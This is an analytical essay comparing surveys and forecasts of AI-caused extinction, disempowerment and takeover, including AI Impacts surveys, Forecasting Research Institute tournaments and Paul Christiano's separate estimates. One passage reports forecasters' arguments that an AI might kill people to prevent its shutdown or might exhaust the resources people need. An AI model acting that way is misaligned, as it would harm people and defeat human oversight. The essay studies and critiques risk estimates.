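Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He objected that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism, a criticism others had made of the 2023 statement. This is a fair criticism of the general version, but specifying a mechanism might not have lowered the estimates. The loss-of-control version at least partly describes one, and researchers who saw it gave higher probabilities.

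Other critics looked at who paid for the survey and who answered it. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and other funders associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and takes extinction risk from AI very seriously. Grace replies that such work has been easy to fund, so her team has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce bias. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, pointed out that the team had not invited authors from the main AI ethics conferences. She also suspected that junior researchers would be more likely to respond because they get less email. The peer-reviewed paper reports that seniority had little effect on estimates for extremely bad outcomes, which answers her concern about junior researchers but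 not the one about ethics researchers.

Grace's main replies address response bias, the possibility that people who fear AI were more willing to take part. The invitation did not mention risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, and the word "extinction" first appears on the third page. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if the least worried 5% had dropped out and the least worried 5% of the rest had skipped the combined question, the median would still have been 5%.

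The headline figure cannot have come only from people who were already very worried about AI. Grace's best evidence for this comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about the topic "a little" or "very little" gave a median answer of 5% on the combined question, the same as everyone else.

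This check cannot detect sceptics who, like Dietterich, did not take part. In 2024 Grace's team gave people who declined a quick way to explain why. Two of the twelve who used it objected to the likely consequences of such research, but twelve answers are too few to show how common that motive was. The known differences between groups seem either small or likely to lower the survey's estimates. Women took part at about two-thirds of the overall rate and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the researchers. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and they gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

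Dietterich also doubted that respondents had analyzed the risk carefully. Grace largely agrees that the numbers are rough, but she sees little sign that people who write 5% mean something far smaller, despite a forecasting study in which people gave drastically lower answers when asked for odds instead of percentages. The surveys' forecasts of AI progress are another reason for caution. Grace and colleagues report that the date by which machines had an even chance of being able to outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the next one, fourteen months later. Forecasts that shift this much so quickly are rough guides, and the estimates of danger may be no more reliable, even though their medians stayed the same.

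Even a perfectly representative sample of flawless forecasters would have given one number for extinction and disempowerment together, so the problem with the combined question would remain.

### Asking what worries researchers most

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, object to asking researchers for the probability of extinction or disempowerment. They argue that the question treats researchers as if they had privileged access to the future, hides the diversity of their views and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed researchers who had posted AI papers online, and analysed 4,260 responses. Of those who answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", 3% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse and misinformation.

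This finding is compatible with a median of 5% on the combined question. Someone can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending humanity and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey seem to have felt this way, since 86% of them thought false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues also counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and the concentration of power (3.9%) separately, so a researcher who mainly feared a loss of human control might have been placed in one of those categories. The 3% is therefore no better than the AI Impacts result as a measure of belief in literal extinction.

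AI Impacts published the spread of answers along with the averages, which bears on the criticism that probabilities hide the diversity of views. On the long-run question, 64% of respondents gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes.

The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their survey, which matches the 7,595 people who started it out of 99,516 invited. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, which matches the number of responses kept in the analysis. If we count only people who finished, the rates are about 5% for O'Donovan and colleagues and 14% for the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

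In a smaller survey from October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether an AI system able to improve itself could plausibly pose a major risk to humanity within five years. About 30% found this very plausible and another 33% somewhat plausible, according to Playtech's Romanian-language article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. This outcome is even looser, because "major risk" could mean extinction, disempowerment or something from which humanity would recover.

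### The combined question among people who already worry

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small event for leaders in work on existential risk and AI safety, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean 34%, with a range from 5% to 95%. Nine answered 70% or more.

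These figures are several times higher than those from AI Impacts, but the question is different. It does not mention AI, so a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic would count if it killed everyone or left the survivors permanently without control over their future. Most respondents were probably thinking mainly of AI, but the 25% is not strictly an estimate of the risk from AI.

The choice of guests matters even more. After the results appeared, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly for their shared views, which the critic guessed represented about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Some guests had also read essays promoting those views before answering. One organiser conceded that an event about existential risk selects for people who take it seriously, but doubted that the essays had changed many answers, since many guests had probably completed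 the survey before reading them. Another critic thought that too few of the guests were leading thinkers for the results to represent the field's leaders.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a still higher average, 50.5%, from a Harvard audience that answered a slightly reworded version of the AI Impacts question before the event. Respondents picked from ranges of probability instead of writing a figure. They had also chosen to attend, so the average reflects who goes to such events more than it reflects the risk from AI.

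The written comments from the summit are more useful than its averages because some respondents explained how they distinguished extinction from disempowerment. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that disempowerment might not make the future bad. Another thought full extinction would be hard to cause. A third suspected that the two outcomes go together, because a humanity that gave up control would probably fare badly.

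Respondents also disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today had disappeared. Another excluded a future in which people deliberately hand power to AI successors that keep many human values. A third asked how much control most people have over their lives even now. Two people who both answered 25% might therefore disagree about the chance that everyone dies and about which futures with survivors to include. In the discussion of the results, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research avoided some of this ambiguity by giving a separate estimate for AI takeover, about 35% within ten years.

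## Forecasting studies that count deaths

The Forecasting Research Institute has mostly defined AI disasters by how many people they kill. This avoids arguments about what counts as disempowerment and lets forecasters estimate the probability of extinction separately. But it also excludes takeovers that kill too few people. If AI systems permanently seized power and killed 700 million people in the process, the event would not meet the institute's definition of a global catastrophe, which requires the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or about 800 million people.

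### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. Some were experts in fields such as AI and synthetic biology, or in existential risk generally. The others were superforecasters, people who had forecast short-range questions with unusual accuracy. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the totals as 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

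Over four stages, participants made their own forecasts, then worked in teams to compare arguments, revise their numbers and write up their reasons. Good write-ups won prizes. Accuracy was harder to reward, because forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked until then. For dates after 2030, the institute therefore used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who predicted best got the highest scores.

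Each participant gave separate probabilities for catastrophe and extinction. Catastrophe meant that AI caused the deaths of more than 10% of humans within five years. Extinction meant that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000". The table gives each group's medians. The expert group included about 30 AI experts. I added the last two rows, which divide each group's median for extinction by its median for catastrophe.

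| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction ÷ catastrophe, AI experts | 6% | 22% | 25% |
| Extinction ÷ catastrophe, superforecasters | 1% | 4% | 18% |

Both groups seem to have thought that an AI catastrophe would probably leave survivors. Quoting the experts' 12% as a chance of extinction would exaggerate their extinction estimate fourfold, and quoting the superforecasters' 2.13% that way would exaggerate theirs more than fivefold. Extinction also makes up a larger share of the catastrophe probability at later dates, which suggests that participants expected later AI systems to be better able to kill everyone.

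The choice of outcome can change which danger looks worse. Superforecasters thought that nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%). Someone comparing AI with nuclear war, as the 2023 statement did, could use these forecasts to rank either as the greater danger.

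The teams' written arguments help explain the gap between catastrophe and extinction. Participants with low estimates argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult logistically, and that an AI system would have little reason to make the effort to hunt down the millions of people who live in remote places. They also said it might look for resources in space. Participants with higher estimates replied that an AI system wouldn't need to hunt anyone down if it used up the resources people need or made the Earth too cold for them. They also thought it might kill people to stop them from shutting it down.

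### What the ratio leaves open

The experts' ratio of 25% is not their chance of extinction given takeover, because some of the catastrophes they had in mind may have involved people using AI as a weapon, without any takeover. The catastrophe figure also leaves out takeovers that kill too few people to count as a catastrophe. A forecaster who gives 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction might put takeover at 30% and expect AI systems to spare most people, in which case the chance of extinction given takeover is at most 10%. Another forecaster with the same two figures might put takeover at 4% and worry mostly about human misuse, in which case it could be as high as 75%.

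Dividing one median by another can also misrepresent individual forecasters. If three forecasters put catastrophe at 4%, 12% and 40%, and extinction at 3%, 1% and 20% respectively, the medians are 12% and 3%, so the ratio is again 25%. But the forecasters' own ratios are 75%, 8% and 50%, with a median of 50%.

The ratio of extinction to catastrophe forecasts was much lower among the fifth of each group that did best at reciprocal scoring. For the 16 superforecasters in that fifth, the median probabilities by 2100 were 1.82% for catastrophe and 0.088% for extinction, a ratio of about 5%. For the five experts, they were 3% and 0.24%, a ratio of 8%. These people were good at predicting what others would say, which may or may not help with predicting catastrophe or extinction. Hadshar points out that superforecasters, a small social group who have often discussed forecasts together, scored better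 than experts because they were better at predicting one another.

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (cheap AI that could fully replace human labour) had arrived by 2070. Hadshar reports that this raised estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts. But the new question was about human extinction without naming a cause. The tournament's medians for extinction from all causes were also 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. Some or all of the increase may therefore come from including other causes, such as nuclear war and pandemics.

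AI was a high priority for participants despite low estimates of extinction. When they divided an imaginary $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Superforecasters put nuclear risk first only when they had to allocate $50 billion in a world that was spending nothing on any of these risks.

### Whom to believe

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side of the disagreement materially changed the other's views over the tournament's four months, despite incentives to share their best arguments. They suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, since their long-range forecasts could not soon be proved wrong and embarrass them. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the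 near future, and they overestimated how worried other people were.

The experts may also have been unusual. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters, and they dropped out more often (51% versus 19%). One reader of the institute's announcement guessed that the experts who joined and stayed were unusually open to unorthodox beliefs. If so, their median would be a poor guide to what AI experts in general think, though that wouldn't show that the superforecasters were right.

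By mid-2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Both groups did far better than educated members of the public, but the typical participant did no better than a simple rule predicting no change or a continuation of current trends.

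Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more than experts. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

The institute found no significant correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their estimates of any long-term risk, so the results do not show that the experts were right about extinction. The questions also covered climate technology, where both groups had expected too much progress and the experts' forecasts were further off. The AI results do weaken one reason for low estimates, the belief that sufficiently advanced AI would be slow to arrive. They are not evidence about whether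 such a system would kill people in remote places, which matters more for the gap between catastrophe and extinction.

### Percentages and odds

The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose answers changed greatly with the wording. Asked for percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction from AI. In a follow-up, the organisers showed people from the same sample ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 2 chance of a coin landing tails, a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of death by lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn would become US president. They then asked the graduates to fill in the X in "1 in X" for each risk. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction from AI.

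The first estimate fell by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Under the second method, the typical graduate thought AI was less likely to kill everyone this century than a particular baby was to become president. A 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while 1 in 30 million means about 270.

The organisers changed two things at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of using odds from the effect of the examples. People may be used to percentages for everyday events and to odds for lotteries. They may also have seen a list of very unlikely events and assumed that extinction belonged among them. Readers of the institute's announcement suggested giving the same unlikely examples as percentages, or using odds with examples of more common events, either of which would help to separate the two explanations.

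Grace, who led the AI Impacts surveys, doubts that this effect explains the 5% median for extinction or disempowerment among AI researchers. She argues that someone who believed the chance was 0.0001%, and felt obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0% or 1%. Many researchers also answered 10% or more, and it would be strange if they too meant minuscule probabilities. She knows of only one study that has found the effect, and adds that even if it is common, answers given as odds might be no more reliable than percentages.

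Her argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks. The graduates' median for extinction from any cause was 5%, yet it fell to 1 in 15 million when the method changed. People can evidently answer 5% without firmly believing that the chance is closer to 5% than to zero. Her point about reliability is stronger, because the second method may have pulled the answers towards the low probabilities of the examples.

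Grace also expects that, if the lower numbers came from more careful thought, people would lower their estimates as they thought more about the subject. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines instead gave similar or slightly higher numbers. This is useful evidence, although people who already find AI alarming are probably more inclined to think about it.

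An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the wording probably affected the tournament's participants less than the public, because most experts had already formed careful views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but a much smaller effect would still matter. If different wording reduced the superforecasters' estimate of the chance of extinction from AI only a hundredfold, it would fall from about 1 in 260 to 1 in 26,000.

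### A longer horizon and a wider range of outcomes

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again to find out why people disagree about AI risk, this time with 22 participants it chose because they disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the tournament. The other eleven, the "concerned" participants, were all experts, and the organisers expected them to put the probability of existential catastrophe above 10%. The organisers found the concerned participants with help from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and summarising each other's views in video calls.

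Rosenberg and colleagues defined existential catastrophe as either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse". A collapse counted if, for at least a million years, the human population stayed below one million or the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year in 2022 dollars. The definition excludes permanent disempowerment if the world remains populous and productive. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the project partly because they moved probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. Someone who read only the results could mistake this change for optimism.

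By the end, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the gap.

The organisers then asked about less extreme outcomes and a longer period. Their widest category, labelled "any bad outcome" in the table, covered extinction, a 50% fall in population, and average human well-being below 4 out of 10, with AI as the cause in each case.

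| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Difference in percentage points | Concerned ÷ sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100 | 20% | 0.12% | 19.9 | 167 |
| More than 60% of people die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 31 | 32 |
| Any bad outcome by 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 27.4 | 4.6 |
| Any bad outcome within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 10 | 1.3 |

Rosenberg and colleagues emphasise the final row, where the groups' estimates look almost alike. Widening the outcome from existential catastrophe to any bad outcome by 2100 cut the ratio between the groups from 167 to 4.6 but increased the difference in percentage points. Only lengthening the horizon reduced both. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, whereas the sceptics put 12% on the following century and 20% on the years from 2200 to 3023.

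The word "extinction" also seems to fit the concerned group's fears much better than the sceptics'. For extinction by 2100, the organisers asked separately about AI systems that kill everyone intentionally, AI systems that do so unintentionally, and people who misuse AI. The concerned group's medians were 12%, 3% and 0.5%, and the sceptics' were 0.02%, 0.01% and 0.03%. Adding medians is a rough method, but it suggests that extinction made up over two-fifths of the concerned group's 35% and less than a hundredth of the sceptics' 7.6%.

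The sceptics gave a median 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. But they thought that people might choose not to deploy such systems widely, that the remaining tasks and the physical world would slow AI down, or that civilisation might collapse and then recover. Several regarded their own estimates as alarmingly high. One saw no reason for governments to treat a 1% and a 25% chance of 60% of humanity dying differently, since both were "too damn high".

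The organisers asked when AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, which was their closest question to one about takeover. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics, three of whom answered "never". A typical concerned participant considered displacement more likely than not by 2045, but gave only a 20% chance of extinction or collapse by 2100. They must have thought there was a substantial chance that AI would be in charge and humanity would survive.

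Some participants didn't regard displacement by AI as a negative outcome, and the takeover question would cover a world in which people had happily handed decisions to trustworthy AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute acknowledged in its summary of the project that its definition of takeover might not match people's intuitions about good and bad futures. It had also wanted a definition of existential catastrophe closer to Ord's, but struggled to write workable criteria for a permanent dystopia or the loss of humanity's potential. Deaths are much easier to count, which may be why these studies focus on them.

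### The expert panel in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced a larger group of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere, who make forecasts about AI every month. The institute's newest figures come from the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, in which panellists estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a global catastrophe, with the same threshold of 10% of humanity dead within five years.

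Each expert gave forecasts for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the "rapid" one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
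|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe this century five times as likely, because it would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some doubted that the death toll would reach 10% of humanity, because smaller disasters might lead governments to impose protections first. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage.

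The 2% and 10% forecasts each assume a particular pace of progress, so neither is the experts' overall forecast. The scenarios' labels are also debatable. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Bouchard (2025) objected that the slow scenario in the panel's first survey already assumed a great deal of progress, such as AI that could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and worried that this would distort people's sense of what was normal. Murphy replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario in 2025. If those respondents are right, the 2% is a forecast for a world in which AI barely improves before 2030.

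Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Experts who gave AI a larger share argued that it was becoming so closely linked to other dangers that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Their estimates may therefore include AI takeovers as well as wars and pandemics in which people remain in charge and use AI to kill.

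The 10% is not a chance of extinction. Multiplying it by the tournament experts' 25% would not give a reliable estimate of that chance, because the panel is a different group of people and its forecast depends on an assumption about AI progress that the tournament's main questions did not include. For the same reasons, the drop from the tournament experts' 12% to the panel's 10% does not show that experts have become less worried.

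## Paul Christiano's separate probabilities for takeover and death

The forecasting studies count deaths, so they miss most takeovers that people survive, while the AI Impacts question combines extinction with disempowerment. In April 2023 Paul Christiano published a short post, *My views on “doom”*, with separate probabilities for AI takeover, for the death of most people and for a permanently damaged future. Christiano had led the team at OpenAI that worked on aligning language models, and by then ran the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. His post is the clearest early attempt to estimate takeover and death separately, and it has enough detail to calculate how much he thought they overlapped.

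### The podcast behind the post

Christiano wrote the post after people misinterpreted a few numbers he had given on a podcast. He didn't name the podcast, but it was almost certainly Bankless, a cryptocurrency show that had released an interview with him a few days earlier. *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'* (Bove, 2023) quotes two estimates from the interview: a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover with many or most humans dead, and "a 50-50 chance of doom" shortly after AI reaches human level. The second number is larger because "doom" covers more than takeovers with mass death, but Christiano doesn't explain in the quoted remarks what else it covers.

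Christiano didn't identify the misreadings either, but the show's publicity illustrates the problem. In *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, Hoffman reported a 10–20% chance that misaligned AI would lead to a "catastrophic outcome for the human race", a phrase that mentions neither takeover nor death. In *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano*, Adams and Hoffman (2023) titled the first segment after the introduction "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI".

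News sites then drew different headlines from the same conversation. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used 50%, while Al-Sibai's *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse* used the top of the lower range. Someone who saw both might have thought Christiano had contradicted himself or one site had made a mistake. Of the three headlines, only Bove's described the outcome, mentioning both the takeover and the deaths.

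### Two distinctions

Christiano first distinguished dying from having a bad future. He thought there was a good chance that AI systems would take over without killing everyone. He used "takeover" to mean a world governed by AI systems that don't share human values and don't care a lot about helping people. He wrote that such a world might not be terrible, but humanity would have given up control over its destiny, and he expected the result to be pretty bad on average.

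The second distinction is between dying from AI and dying soon after AI arrives. AI and other technologies might speed up change so much that something else, such as a more destructive war, kills people a few years later. Christiano wouldn't describe those deaths as "from AI", but he doubted that most people would find the difference comforting. The Center for AI Safety's statement about "extinction from AI" came out a month later, and its wording doesn't make clear whether such deaths would count.

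### How the numbers add up

Two of the three main estimates cover the ten years after people build "powerful AI", meaning AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Outcome | Probability | What makes up the total |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15%: AI systems that humans build take over. 7%: those systems don't, but they build smarter AI and a takeover follows later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11%: because of a takeover. 9%: for other reasons, such as war or terrorism |
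| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22%: takeover. 9%: most humans die without a takeover. 15%: other damage |

The final 15% covers futures in which people drive themselves crazy, create a permanent dystopia or make commitments they can't undo. One reader was surprised that Christiano put the risk of such mistakes so close to the risk of takeover.

The three totals overlap, so nobody should add them together. A takeover that kills most people, for example, belongs in all three. Sorting the same numbers into futures that exclude one another makes the relationship between death and takeover easier to see:

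| Future | Probability | Are most people dead within ten years? |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover that kills most people | 11% | Yes |
| AI takeover that most people survive | 11% | No |
| Most people die without a takeover | 9% | Yes |
| Other irreversible damage | 15% | No |
| None of these | 54% | No |

Christiano didn't publish the figure in the second row, which is 22% minus 11%. On his numbers, about half of takeovers kill most people. Futures with irreversible damage in which most people survive total 26 points (11 + 15), or 57% of the 46, so someone who heard only "46% doom" and assumed it meant mass death would be wrong about more than half of that probability.

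The calculation has the same form as the one for extinction at the start of the report: 22% × 50% + 9% = 20%. Nearly half of that 20% comes from the 9% for futures without a takeover. Christiano's numbers therefore give 11%, not 20%, for the danger of AI systems turning on people and killing them.

The figure of one half may be slightly too low, because the 11% covers only deaths within ten years of powerful AI, and a takeover could kill most people later. One reader calculated that if another 3% of futures contained a takeover with later deaths, the share would rise to 14 out of 22, or 64%. Christiano replied to a related question that he expected almost all takeovers to happen within those ten years, but the deaths could still come later.

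Another commenter made a similar split from scratch and arrived at a 24% chance of takeover and a 31% chance of doom. They imagined many humans living reasonable lives in about half of the takeovers, which brought the chance of everyone dying down to 15–20%. The commenter thought the similarity between the two people's numbers mostly reflected how little information such estimates contain, rather than supporting the numbers.

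### How much weight the numbers can bear

The post gives no estimate for extinction in the strict sense. When a reader asked, Christiano confirmed that "most" meant more than half, so a future with three billion survivors would count towards the 20%. His probability of extinction within ten years could therefore be at most 20%, and was probably lower, since he described the world as reasonably robust against extinction but not against takeover. The reader who discussed later deaths guessed that everyone would die in fewer than 70% of the futures in which most people die, which would put extinction below 14%, but Christiano never endorsed that guess.

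Even Christiano once conflated extinction with the death of most humans. In his breakdown of the 46%, he called the 9% an "additional extinction probability", although the same 9% appears earlier as the chance that most humans die without a takeover. He later admitted that he had been imprecise and had assumed the two probabilities were very similar. This matters for the total because a war that killed 60% of humanity might leave survivors who could rebuild, so the damage wouldn't be irreversible. If half of the 9% came from such cases, the 46% should be 41.5%.

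Christiano also said that the chance of most people dying was fairly close to his estimate of expected fatalities. With eight billion people alive, 20% comes to 1.6 billion expected deaths. The two figures can match even if many people survive in the futures where most die. For example, if those futures have a 20% chance and an average of 80% of people die in them, they contribute 16 percentage points to expected fatalities. The remaining futures contribute the other 4 points if an average of 5% of people die in them.

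These calculations are more exact than the beliefs behind them. Christiano told readers to treat his percentages as having "0.5 significant figures", and wrote that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after without having learned anything new. Only the 15% for takeover by human-built systems had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that. The share of takeovers that kill most people could therefore easily be a third or two-thirds. Either figure would still leave a clear gap between the probabilities of takeover and mass death, and the case for reporting them separately depends on that gap more than on the exact numbers.

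The estimates also account for people's efforts to prevent a disaster. Christiano thought that if people made no effort to avoid a takeover, the chance that human-built systems would take over was more like 50% than 15%. If they kept neglecting the problem indefinitely and nothing else went wrong, he thought an eventual takeover might be 80–90% likely, though he doubted that "no effort" was clearly enough defined to support a firm number.

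None of the estimates has a calendar date. The ten-year period starts when powerful AI arrives, so the estimates can't be compared directly with Hubinger's for the next decade or with forecasts for 2100. The estimates are also more than three years old. In September 2026 Christiano still wrote of most people dying if humans lost control of superintelligence, but the remarks Axios quotes contain no new percentages.

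Christiano didn't think separating the two probabilities should change everyone's priorities. He thought people's survival would depend mainly on AI systems caring about them a small amount. He wrote that it matters whether the chance of everyone literally dying is 10%, 50% or 90%, but that it made little difference to what he worked on, because a world whose AI systems don't care much about humans seemed bad for people whether or not they all died. That is a reasonable view for a researcher trying to prevent takeovers, but it is less helpful to a person who wants to know their own chance of being killed.

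### What happens to the numbers in p(doom) lists

Lists of p(doom) figures usually give one number per person, so the compiler must choose among Christiano's. An appendix to *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists him at 46%, after a sentence about "extinction risk". Read as an extinction estimate, that figure is more than double the 20% he gave for most people dying, and that 20% includes outcomes in which billions survive. The appendix also includes a diagram of Christiano's view and a warning that definitions of doom vary. Anyone who copies the list without the warning will attribute to him an extinction estimate he didn't make.

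An earlier list, Astral Codex Ten's *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (2023), has the same problem with other people's numbers. It introduces its figures by contrasting people who think the risk of human extinction is zero with people who think it is any other number. It then puts the computer scientist Scott Aaronson at 2%, Christiano at 10–20% and the forecaster Eli Lifland at 35%. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a more careful list, has a column for what each person was estimating. In that list, Aaronson's 2% is for the AI race playing a central part in humanity's extinction, whereas Lifland's 35% is for a takeover by misaligned AI this century. These two figures therefore don't establish that Lifland was far more worried about extinction than Aaronson, though he may have been.

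Geoffrey Hinton is usually listed at 10–20%. In December 2024 the Irish Examiner's *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity* reported this as the chance of human extinction within three decades, but put only the percentages in quotation marks. According to Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*, Hinton gave CBS News the same range in 2025 as the chance that AI systems "will take over", and called it a "wild guess". In September 2026 Axios again reported the range as his estimate for extinction. Hinton may have sometimes meant extinction and sometimes takeover, or he may think that one would lead to the other. He has also put his personal estimate of the existential threat above 50%, and gives the lower range to allow for other experts' opinions.

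Dario Amodei's 25%, the top of the range in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, is harder to classify. He told Axios it was the chance of things going "really, really badly", which could mean extinction, a dictatorship or a war. Axios later listed it with Hinton's figure for extinction in an article about the extinction debate.

Toby Ord's 10% is much clearer. It is his probability of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120, and his definition of existential catastrophe includes ones that people survive. AI Impacts lists a second estimate from Ord, a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control of its future if something more intelligent than humans is created this century. The two estimates would be consistent if Ord thought there was roughly a 50% chance of creating such a thing.

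| Person | Figure | What the figure covers | Must everyone die? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2019 | 10% | How much worse the future is, on average, because people fail to align AI | No |
| Christiano, podcast, 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover with many or most humans dead | No |
| Christiano, post, 2023 | 46% | Irreversible damage to humanity's future within ten years of powerful AI | No |
| Hinton, 2025 | 10–20% | AI systems take over | No |
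| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Unclear |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120 | No |
| Lifland, 2022 | 35% | Takeover by misaligned AI this century | No |
| Aaronson, 2023 | 2% | The AI race plays a central part in human extinction | Yes |

Christiano's 2019 figure is the expected loss in the future's value, not the probability of a particular event. A 10% expected loss could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half of that value. In December 2023, AI Impacts still marked this figure as his most recent estimate, although he had posted newer ones eight months earlier. Even a list with clear definitions can therefore mislead readers if it is out of date.

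Comparing an estimate with other risks can also mislead readers about which outcome it refers to. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values*, compiled by a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, explains that p(doom) most often refers to AI taking over and that people use different definitions. But it ranks the estimates alongside Russian roulette, a gunshot wound to the chest and a year of weekly BASE jumping. Those comparisons all involve one person's risk of dying, so readers may take the AI estimates as chances of death too.

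Extinction is a small part of the total AI risk in a breakdown by the forecaster Peter Wildeford. AI Impacts adds up five of his scenarios to get a total of about 25% by 2100, though Wildeford has since revised it. Of that 25%, 13 points come from a rogue AI system that gains control of the world without causing complete extinction, 7 from futures in which AI is broadly aligned but people abuse animals or digital minds, and 4 from a group of people who use AI to seize power. Only 1.2 points, about a twentieth of the total, involve human extinction. In Christiano's 46%, extinction could account for anything up to 43% of the total.

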